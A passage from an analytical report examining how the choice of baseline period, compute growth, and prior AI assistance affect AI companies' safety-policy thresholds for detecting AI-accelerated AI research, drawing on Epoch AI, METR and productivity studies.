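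Errors in the measured speedup move the crossing date just as a change of baseline does. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the speedup at Anthropic as about 1.3x to 3x. At the growth rate in the example, a company takes 1.8 years to go from 1.3x to 3x, so uncertainty of that size moves the date more than the choice between the oldest baseline and 2024. More data can narrow this uncertainty, but the baseline would still have to be chosen.

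A company can make up for these delays by acting on a forecast. Anthropic's version 3.4 counts a doubled rate that the company will "observe or expect". A forecast six months ahead would cancel the delay from a one-year average, but it depends on knowing how fast the rate is growing. On the 2024 baseline in the example, the company reaches 2x one doubling time after the start of 2025. A forecaster would therefore put the crossing in January 2026 if they expected the rate to double every 12 months, or in January 2027 if they expected it to take 24 months.

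## Compute growth inside the baseline period

A baseline for overall AI progress includes the effects of bigger training runs as well as better research. Automating research mainly speeds up software progress, which is only part of the total, so if training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software progress has to more than double before a company crosses a 2x threshold. Faster compute growth could take a company past the threshold without any research automation, and slower growth could keep it below the threshold even if it automates a lot of research.

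### Where the 35x came from

On a logarithmic scale, training compute (4.2x) accounts for 40 percent of Anthropic's old baseline rate of 35x a year, algorithms (2.8x) for 29 percent and improvements after the main training run (3x) for 31 percent. In the policy's footnote, Anthropic linked to a source for each of the first two factors but not for the third.

The compute factor is Epoch AI's estimate for models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out. Epoch found that growth slowed around 2018 and then averaged 4.2x a year until May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. The slowdown probably explains why Anthropic's baseline starts in 2018. The estimate leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017 that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the growth rate after 2018 to 3.3x a year. That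 would reduce Anthropic's baseline to about 28x a year and its 2x threshold from about 1,200x to about 770x.

The algorithmic factor comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, equivalent to a 2.8x gain each year. Their data cover 2012 to 2023, so Anthropic's "2018–2024" baseline relies partly on an average that starts six years too early. If algorithms improved faster after 2018 than before, the 35x is too low for 2018–2024.

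The third factor has the least support. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, noted that Anthropic gave no reasoning for it. He found figures for individual techniques, which usually improve efficiency by 5x to 30x each, but no other estimate of a yearly rate. If the true factor was 2x, the baseline was about 24x a year and the threshold for a 2x speedup was about 550x. If it was 5x, the baseline was about 59x and the threshold about 3,500x.

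### How much faster software progress has to be

Better algorithms and later improvements both count as software progress. Let c be the logarithm of yearly growth in training compute, and s the logarithm of yearly growth from software. Baseline progress is then c + s, and a threshold with multiplier M requires M × (c + s). If compute keeps its old pace, it still supplies c, so software has to supply the rest:

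M × (c + s) − c

Dividing by s gives the required speedup in software progress:

M + (M − 1) × c / s

The second term is the extra work that software has to do because compute is not speeding up.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x a year, or 9x combined, so doubling the pace means 81x growth in a year. Compute still grows 3x, so algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27x, which is three years' worth of progress in one (3 × 3 × 3). By the same calculation, a 5x threshold requires nine years' worth in one.

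With the 35x baseline, software grew 8.4x a year. Software progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast, or nearly 300x a year, to reach a 2x threshold, and 7.7 times as fast to reach a 5x threshold.

The required speedup is higher if software progress was slow during the baseline period. Ho's best guess is that software progress, counting all stages of training, is now 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. The table applies rates from that range to a baseline period in which training compute grows 5x a year, Epoch's current figure for frontier language models.

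| Software growth in the baseline period | Software speedup needed for 2x overall | Software speedup needed for 5x overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 4.3x | 14.3x |
| 3x a year | 3.5x | 10.9x |
| 10x a year | 2.7x | 7.8x |
| 50x a year | 2.4x | 6.6x |

AI has to raise researchers' productivity by even more than this. By Kwa's rule of thumb, if computing power for experiments stays fixed, researchers must become about 7.4 times as productive to triple the pace of research, as in Anthropic's example.

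These differences are easy to miss. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), forecasters answered questions about a "3X acceleration of progress", which METR defined in terms of growth in effective compute. METR saw signs that some forecasters had understood its concepts differently. In Anthropic's example, a 3x acceleration under METR's definition would require software progress to be five times as fast.

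### When compute growth changes

The formula changes if training compute no longer grows at its baseline pace. If its new logarithmic growth rate is c′, the required software speedup is:

M + (M × c − c′) / s

The table applies this to Anthropic's example. The first row is the baseline.

| Compute growth a year | Software growth a year | Software speedup | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3x | 1x | 1x |
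| 3x | 27x | 3x | 2x |
| 9x | 9x | 2x | 2x |
| 27x | 3x | 1x | 2x |
| None | 9x | 2x | 1x |
| None | 81x | 4x | 2x |

In the fourth row, the company crosses a 2x threshold through compute alone. This is unlikely to last, because no company can keep multiplying its training compute by 27 every year. With the 35x baseline, crossing the threshold this way would take compute growth of nearly 150x a year. In the third row, which is more realistic, faster compute growth lets the company cross the threshold with less automation than it would otherwise need.

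A burst of compute growth can also cause a brief false alarm. When Anthropic's Mythos model scored above the previous trend on coding tasks, Todd considered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. That would have brought future capabilities forward without changing the long-run pace. Suppose the company in the example fits two years of compute growth into one year and has none the next. With steady software progress, its overall speedup is 1.5x in the first year and 0.5x in the second.

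The fifth row shows the opposite error. AI has doubled the pace of software progress, but training compute has stopped growing, so overall progress is no faster than before. The company appears not to have accelerated, even though it is much closer to the situation the threshold is supposed to detect.

Anthropic's current policy protects against the first error but not the second. It requires that automation be a plausible cause of the doubling, which Cotra reads as ruling out acceleration from compute or other inputs. METR concluded that compute growth did not explain Anthropic's acceleration in 2026. But the policy has no rule that lowers the threshold when compute growth slows. A company in the fifth row would cross Anthropic's threshold only if its models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost.

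### Compute growth before and after 2024

The choice between 2018–2024 and 2020–2024 makes little difference to the compute part of the baseline. Epoch found that training compute for the largest language models grew about 5x a year from mid-2020 to May 2024, compared with 4.2x for the largest models of all kinds after 2018. Replacing 4.2x with 5x in Anthropic's calculation raises the baseline from 35x to 42x a year, which is 5 percent faster on a logarithmic scale, so any large difference between the baselines for the two periods must come mainly from software.

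Compute growth in 2024 alone is too hard to measure. Companies train few frontier models in a year, so one unusually large run can greatly change the estimate. Even with data from February 2022 to May 2024, Epoch's 90% confidence interval for compute growth in notable models was 1.5x to 11.8x a year. OpenAI knows how much compute it used in 2024, but outsiders can't reliably separate the effects of compute and software in its baseline.

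Estimates of compute growth for 2025 and 2026 don't all agree. In *Trends in AI* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. Because that trend covers six years, one slow year would barely change it. In July 2026, the largest training run Epoch knew of was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, though companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce.

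Total computing capacity is easier to track and has kept growing quickly. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and expected the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in 2026. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

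| Period | Growth a year (90% confidence interval) | What is growing |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x (3.6x–4.9x) | Training compute, ten largest models |
| Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x (3.1x–7.3x) | Training compute, ten largest language models |
| 2020 to 2026 | 5x (4x–6x) | Training compute, frontier language models |
| 2023 to 2025 | 3x | OpenAI's data-centre capacity |
| 2026 (forecast) | About 4x | Computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic |

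Total computing capacity is a poor measure of training compute, because companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A company could double its capacity and use all of the increase for experiments, or keep its capacity constant and use more of it for one large training run.

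Training compute may also grow more slowly soon. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stop getting longer and nothing makes up for it, compute growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x. Anthropic's old baseline assumed compute growth of 4.2x a year. If growth fell from that rate to 2x, software progress would have to be about 3 times as fast to reach a 2x threshold, up from 2.7 times.

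### Software gains that depend on compute

The formulas treat compute and software as separate, but some software improvements help more in larger training runs. If much of the measured software progress came from using the same methods at a larger scale, that progress would slow when compute growth slowed.

Ho and colleagues assumed that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. They also tried models in which the benefits of scale changed over time, but found that this added little. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small language models with different combinations of methods. Most of the individual changes they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two and saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

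The big exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The older LSTM design needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute typical of notable 2023 models and estimated a 352-fold advantage for the Transformer. They attributed a further 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at large scale.

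On a logarithmic scale, these two changes together account for 88 percent of the total gain reconstructed for 2012–2023. That total was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1x a year, compared with the 2.8x a year that Anthropic took from Ho and colleagues.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that the rate of software progress depends on which older method is used as the reference. Suppose a company trains larger and larger modern Transformers without changing the method. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, but their advantage over simpler Transformers stays at 2x, which counts as no progress. A baseline for software progress therefore needs a fixed reference method as well as a fixed period.

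Scale-dependence makes both errors from the previous tables worse. Suppose that in Anthropic's example, half of software growth comes from using existing methods in larger training runs:

- If compute stops growing, software growth falls from 3x to 1.7x a year. Overall progress drops to a quarter of its old pace, not half.
- If compute growth rises from 3x to 9x a year, software seems to progress 1.5 times as fast, even though research has not sped up. The overall speedup is 1.75x, not 1.5x.
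- If compute grows at its old pace, the half of software progress that comes from new research has to run five times as fast to reach a 2x threshold, not three times.

The true share is very uncertain. The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the estimates for 2023 rely on extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the key difference between LSTMs and Transformers by 25 percent, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But they did not run experiments on improvements in training data, and their study stops at 2023, before reasoning models.

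Ho thinks better data is a more convincing explanation for the most recent progress than scale, because capabilities kept rising while training compute grew little. If he is right, software progress may depend less on compute now than it did in 2018–2024. A simple split between compute and software would then be least accurate for the years in Anthropic's old baseline.

### A baseline for software progress alone

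A company could avoid much of this problem by setting its threshold in terms of software progress. It would cross a 2x threshold when software progress reached twice its baseline rate, however fast compute was growing. In Anthropic's example, that means software growth of 9x a year instead of 27x. If compute keeps its old pace, overall progress is then only 1.5 times as fast, so the company crosses the software threshold before it would cross a 2x threshold for overall progress.

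Google DeepMind took this approach in its first framework, which gave a 3x speedup in algorithmic progress as an example. Under the assumptions in Anthropic's example, that is exactly equivalent to a 2x threshold for overall progress.

Compute growth would still affect a software baseline. A company that gives its researchers much more computing power for experiments may find better methods sooner without any help from AI. Methods that work better at larger scale would also look better as training runs grew. The company would still have to show that automation caused the speedup.

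Measurement is the bigger problem. Researchers usually estimate software progress as the part of a capability gain that compute doesn't explain, so any error in the compute figures becomes an error in the software figure. Ho's interval of 2x to 50x a year shows how uncertain the result is. A company whose software improves 9x a year would have a speedup of 3.2x if the baseline rate was 2x, but only 0.6x if it was 50x. Using the same method for both periods would cancel some of the error, but not errors that affect one period more than the other, such as those from missing data on compute used after the main training run. That compute has become more important since 2024.

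Estimates of software progress also vary widely depending on how it is defined. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6x a year when the amount of data and model size are held fixed. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Matching an existing model can be much easier than building a better one, partly because developers can train a new model on an older model's output.

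Measuring efficiency at a fixed level of capability can also miss progress at the frontier. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Hernandez and Brown warned that this figure might greatly understate progress, because it left out the work that made new capabilities possible.

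AI companies could measure software progress better than outsiders because they know how much compute they used and could retrain models with old and new methods at several scales. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish training compute for models since 2024, and suggest that efficiency estimates at several scales would also help.

A more practical option is to keep the threshold for overall progress but publish the growth in training compute for both the baseline period and the present. Outsiders could then estimate the software speedup. Suppose the company in Anthropic's example reports an overall speedup of 1.6x, below its 2x threshold. If it also reports that compute growth has fallen from 3x to 2x a year, readers can work out that its software progress is about 2.6 times as fast as before.

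## AI assistance already present in the baseline period

Some researchers were using AI tools during at least part of each company's baseline period, so the baseline rate already includes some AI-assisted progress. A 5x threshold is therefore somewhat more than five times the pace of research without AI. The difference is small for baselines that end in 2024 or earlier, but large for those that include much of 2025 or 2026.

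### Correcting for earlier assistance

Let u be the factor by which AI assistance raised the rate of progress during the baseline period. If the rate without AI would have been b₀, the baseline rate is u × b₀, and a threshold with multiplier M requires a rate of M × u × b₀, which is M × u times the rate without AI. If u is 1.1, a 5x threshold requires 5.5 times the rate without AI, and a 2x threshold requires 2.2 times that rate.

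Earlier assistance also delays the crossing date by ln(u) / k years. If the rate of progress doubles every 18 months, a u of 1.1 delays the crossing by two and a half months, and a u of 1.5 delays it by ten and a half.

Whether to correct the baseline for AI assistance depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to trigger safeguards when research moves too fast for safety work to keep up, only the actual speed matters, and five times the 2024 pace is equally fast however much AI contributed to that pace. The correction matters if the threshold is meant to measure how much AI has sped up research.

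AI assistance in the baseline period also matters when comparing forecasts. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the speedup from AI relative to research with "no post-2024 AIs", so its baseline includes the AI of 2024. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, compares today's staff with staff who have no AI, or only AI from 2020.

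### When the tools arrived

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, became generally available in June 2022, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code much as people did at any other technology company until 2023. From 2023 to 2025, they copied short pieces of code from chatbots into their text editors. In 2025 they began using coding agents, which can edit whole files. Anthropic released its own agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025.

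Copilot was available for about 20 months of Anthropic's old six-year baseline, half of the 2020–2024 period, and all of 2024. Claude Code was released after all three periods ended.

Averaging over earlier years dilutes the effect further. Suppose AI raised the pace of progress by 3 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024, and progress without AI would have been equally fast every year. Then u is 1.005 for early 2018 to early 2024, about 1.03 for 2020–2024, and 1.10 for 2024 alone.

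### Controlled studies of developers

Most controlled studies measure how AI affects programming, not AI research as a whole. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which developers built a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot finished in 55.8 percent less time. The task was unusually favourable to AI because it was small and self-contained, and probably resembled much of the model's training data.

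Gains were smaller in ordinary work. In field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers accounted for most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. Researchers at a leading AI company are probably more like the senior developers. Counting completed tasks can also exaggerate the benefit, because developers may split the same work into smaller pieces.

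The closest match to a 2024 baseline is a randomised trial at Google, which builds frontier models. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task, using the company's internal tools from the summer of 2024. AI cut the time they needed by about 21 percent, though the confidence interval was wide.

A trial with newer tools found the opposite effect. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers working on large projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20 percent. If tools from early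 2025 slowed these developers down, tools from 2024 are unlikely to have helped them much. AI may be more useful for the short experimental programs that AI researchers often write, because these don't have to meet the strict standards of a mature project.

METR began a follow-up trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18 percent for developers from the first trial, with an interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For new recruits, it estimated a 4 percent cut, with an interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase.

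Both figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure the gain reliably.

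These results are difficult to combine into one number. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a review of the research, counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used only five. The review found no simple conclusion that holds in every setting.

### From coding speed to the rate of progress

A large gain in coding speed produces a much smaller gain in overall progress, partly because people change what they work on when some tasks take less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day. If AI doubles the speed of the code changes, the same work takes six hours, a gain of 33 percent. If the engineer then uses the two spare hours to write four more code changes, the full day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50 percent.

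The gain in value normally lies between those two figures. In this example it is 41 percent, if value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes. The gap between the two figures widens as AI gets faster. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the original work speeds up by 67 percent, value rises by 124 percent and the new work speeds up by 200 percent.

Estimates based on what people now do with AI are likely too high. METR (2026) used records of coding sessions in January 2026 to estimate that seven of its technical staff completed AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. It treated these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

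Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. Kwa estimates that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output made researchers 2.8 times as productive, and this estimate changes little with how well extra code can substitute for other work. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers would now spend only 17 percent of their time on code, so they must be coding about 23 times as fast to explain the eightfold rise, and their total output is 2.75 times the old level. If it is a very good substitute, they spend 95 percent of their time on code but write it only 4.2 times as fast, and their total output is 3.07 times as high as before.

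The estimate drops to 2.3–2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. All these figures assume that researchers divide their time sensibly. If they write extra code because it is fun or easy, their useful output has risen less.

By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, the 2.8x gain in researcher output becomes a 1.8x speedup in research, and a further step reduces it again. In his article for Redwood Research, he estimates that software accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, the speedup in overall progress is:

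(2/3) × speedup in research + 1/3

An eightfold rise in code output has made research 1.8 times as fast, which has made overall AI progress only about 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress would require researchers to be about 5.3 times as productive.

Experiments would remain a bottleneck even if AI could do all the coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that an AI able to speed up coding about 100-fold would speed up software progress only fivefold.

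### How large the correction is for 2024

The same steps give a rough u for each study of the tools available around 2024. Except in the last row, the table assumes that researchers spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. The last row comes from a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), in which the median respondent estimated that AI had raised the total value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025.

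| Evidence | Gain in coding | Gain in researcher output | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, simple task | 2.26x | 1.50x | 1.17 |
| Field experiments, completed tasks | 1.26x | 1.12x | 1.04 |
| Paradis and colleagues, Google engineers | 1.27x | 1.13x | 1.04 |
| Becker and colleagues, early-2025 tools | 0.84x | 0.92x | 0.97 |
| METR survey, March 2025 | Not separated | 1.3x | 1.10 |

The highest and lowest figures are poor guides to 2024. The JavaScript task was too easy, and the trial that found a slowdown covered only a few developers in an unusually demanding setting. The survey asked people to recall a time shortly after 2024, and people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

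Anthropic's internal figures also suggest a small effect. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, and Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before Claude Code arrived. These figures don't rule out some benefit, because code that engineers pasted from a chatbot may have counted as their own, and output per person might have fallen without AI as the company grew.

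A reasonable estimate of u for 2024 is about 1.05, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 1.1. That would raise OpenAI's 5x threshold to 5.25x and delay its crossing by about five weeks if the rate doubles every 18 months. In the earlier worked example, choosing 2024 instead of the oldest baseline delayed the crossing by 1.2 years. Prior assistance is therefore too small a problem to rule out 2024 as a baseline.

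The uncertainty in Greenblatt's rule doesn't change this conclusion. He considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, which give a u between 1.02 and 1.06 for the Google trial. The same trial gives a larger correction, 1.13, for OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns researchers' output relative to 2024.

### Baselines that include 2025 or 2026

The correction grows quickly after 2024. Kwa gives Anthropic's code output per contributor for three recent quarters, relative to 2021–2024. The table converts each figure into a speedup in overall progress, which would be the value of u for a baseline covering that quarter.

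| Quarter | Code output | Researcher output | Speed of research | u | What a 5x threshold would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.3x | 1.2 | 6.0x |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8x | 2.4x | 1.6x | 1.4 | 7.1x |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8x | 2.8x | 1.8x | 1.5 | 7.6x |

These figures may be too high because they aren't adjusted for wordier or less useful code. They may also be too low because they exclude any help from AI outside coding. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged.

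Other estimates for the spring of 2026 vary widely. Greenblatt guessed in April that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work 1.55 times as fast, which implies a u of about 1.2. If the staff's own median estimate of a fourfold gain were right, u would be 1.75. The correction is larger than for 2024 and much less certain. A 2x threshold with a baseline from spring 2026 could mean from about 2.4x to 3.5x the pace without AI.

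OpenAI's research has changed just as much. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. People still set the priorities and often had to step in during longer tasks, so this doesn't mean research was four times as fast. But a baseline from that month would describe a company that already relied heavily on AI.

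A brief description of a baseline can hide the AI assistance already present in it. Anthropic first compares its eightfold rise in code output with 2021–2025, but later in the same article compares it with 2024. The choice matters because output had already reached 2.5 times its old level by the last quarter of 2025. Compared with that quarter alone, the increase is only 3.2-fold.

### How a rolling baseline absorbs each speedup

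With a rolling baseline, u keeps rising because each year's AI assistance becomes part of the next comparison. Suppose progress without AI would stay at 10 index points a year, and AI raises the actual rate by 30 percent every year. The table compares a fixed baseline of 10 points with a rolling baseline equal to the average of the previous two years.

| Year | Rate (points a year) | Speedup on the fixed baseline | Speedup on the rolling baseline | Rate needed for 2x on the rolling baseline |
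|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 1.3x | 1.3x | 20.0 |
| 2 | 16.9 | 1.7x | 1.5x | 23.0 |
| 3 | 22.0 | 2.2x | 1.5x | 29.9 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 2.9x | 1.5x | 38.9 |
| 5 | 37.1 | 3.7x | 1.5x | 50.5 |
| 6 | 48.3 | 4.8x | 1.5x | 65.7 |
| 7 | 62.7 | 6.3x | 1.5x | 85.4 |

On the fixed baseline, the company passes 2x in year 3 and 5x in year 7. On the rolling baseline, it stays at about 1.5x, as in the earlier example. By year 7, it would need 85 points a year to reach a nominal 2x, which is more than eight times the pace without AI.

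If the rate rose by 3 points a year instead of 30 percent, the rolling speedup would peak at 1.4x in year 2 and fall to 1.2x by year 7, even though the company would by then be moving at 3.1 times its original pace.

METR's survey shows the same effect in people's estimates of their own work. The median respondent put AI's effect on the value of their work at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. The last two figures are only about 1.5 and 1.25 times those of the year before, so AI could make someone's work 2.5 times as valuable without its value ever doubling within a year.

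### The case for a recent baseline

A recent baseline is easier to measure. Anthropic's record of code output starts in 2021, so the company cannot report its own pace for 2018. Old and new models are also hard to compare on the same tests. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, models went from low single-digit scores to near the maximum in two years. A test hard enough for today's models would be almost useless for comparing models from 2018 and 2019.

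Researchers can also describe recent work more easily, since many remember how long an experiment took in 2024 but far fewer were working on frontier models in 2018. Memory is still weak evidence. Developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points soon after doing the work. METR recommends surveying managers or people who study productivity, who may give less biased answers.

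Some useful data don't go back to 2024. OpenAI reported that experiments per researcher reached a record high in August 2026, but it began tracking this number only in January 2025, just after its baseline year ended. A 2025 baseline would let OpenAI use these data from the start.

Better data on the actual pace don't show what the pace would have been without AI. That pace is becoming harder to estimate because developers increasingly refuse to work without AI. The year 2024 is a good compromise because it is recent enough for companies to have decent records but ended before coding agents became central to their work.

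A company that wants a later baseline could lower its multiplier to compensate. If AI assistance were the only thing that had changed since 2024, a 5x threshold on the 2024 baseline would equal a threshold of about 3.3x to 3.5x on Anthropic's pace in the second quarter of 2026. The equivalent would range from about 4.4x using Greenblatt's guess to 3x using the staff's estimate, so the company would have to determine how much AI was already helping before choosing the new multiplier.

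## Changes in the pace of progress during the baseline period

AI tools added only about 5 percent to the pace of progress in 2024, but the pace changed a lot around that time. A baseline rate is an average, so it describes a period well only if progress was steady. In Epoch AI's data, the best score on the ECI rose by about 10 points in 2022, 7 in 2023, 16 in 2024 and 12 in 2025. A company that kept up the pace of 2024 would be faster than a 2022–2023 baseline but would only match a 2024 baseline, even if AI did none of its research.

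### Trends in time horizons

METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that predicts the model's chance of completing a task from how long the task takes a human expert, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated this estimate in January 2026, using 228 tasks instead of 170, and found much shorter doubling times for recent models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The last column of the table compares that pace with each of the January estimates.

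| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Speedup in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 1.8x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1.2x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 0.8x |

The period since 2019 includes the recent fast years, so the 1.8x figure understates how much the pace has changed. The 0.8x figure doesn't show that progress slowed in 2026, because METR had moved to newer, harder tasks by November and the 89-day figure is based on only a few models.

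Changing the tasks can change the trend even when the models stay the same. The new tasks in January cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. They lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 57 and 35 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, widening the gap between the older and newer models.

Errors in the human completion times matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain time estimates, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but an error that scales every horizon equally doesn't change how fast they grow. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would make recent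 horizons look too short.

### The breakpoint in the ECI

Epoch AI looked for a similar change in the ECI. It took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, kept the 17 that had set a new record, and fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a breakpoint. Of 5,000 possible breakpoints, April 8, 2024 fit best. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, a ratio of 1.85.

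Two lines fitted better than one, even after a penalty for the extra flexibility, and did so in 80 to 90 percent of resampled datasets, depending on the penalty. The size and date of the change are less certain, with 90 percent intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. Epoch did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve in this analysis, so progress may have sped up gradually. For METR's time horizons, Epoch found a smaller acceleration of 40 percent, starting in October 2024.

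We can estimate a rough rate for each baseline period from Epoch's two slopes, if we assume that scores also rose by 8.3 points a year before December 2021. The table compares these rates with the slope after the breakpoint and with a newer estimate. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

| Baseline period | Baseline rate (points a year) | Speedup at 15.5 points a year | Speedup at 14 points a year |
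|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 to early 2024 | 8.3 | 1.9x | 1.7x |
| 2020–2024 | 9.4 | 1.6x | 1.5x |
| 2024 | 13.6 | 1.1x | 1.0x |

The pace of progress nearly doubled in 2024, before AI automated much research. The gain that year was 16.5 points, 1.96 times the yearly average for 2022–2023, and AI assistance explains very little of the increase. From a pace of 15.5 points a year, a further speedup of 8 percent would have been enough to reach 2x on Anthropic's old baseline.

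Anthropic's original clause used effective compute, which may not have sped up in the same way. But version 3.0 of its policy named no measure, so a reader could have used the ECI and concluded that progress people had made themselves almost met the threshold. METR's 2026 estimate for Anthropic avoids this problem because its baseline starts in March 2024, after almost all of the slower period.

### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

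The leading explanation for the change is a new emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. AI companies used it to build reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024.

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later models. On the three measures that showed acceleration, the best fit was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. With data up to September 2026, ECI scores rise by 14 points a year on the reasoning line and 6 on the other, a ratio of about 2.2 before rounding. The reasoning line also starts 4.7 points higher, which equals almost nine months of progress at the non-reasoning models' pace.

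The acceleration also appears where reinforcement learning should help most. The three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Companies have not emphasized that kind of work in their recent training. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

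The timing fits less well, because Epoch's breakpoint in the ECI came five months before o1-preview, and even the late end of its interval is a few weeks before that release. Both the method and the data probably made the date too early. The fitted lines have to meet, so they cannot represent a sudden jump, and the steeper line has to start sooner to reach the later scores. Epoch's original data also gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132 in May 2024, but its newer data give the May version only 127 and a separate version from late September 133.

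Epoch also warns that, within a few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power while they answered, and trained them to write out their reasoning. The capability scores alone are not enough to separate the effects of these changes.

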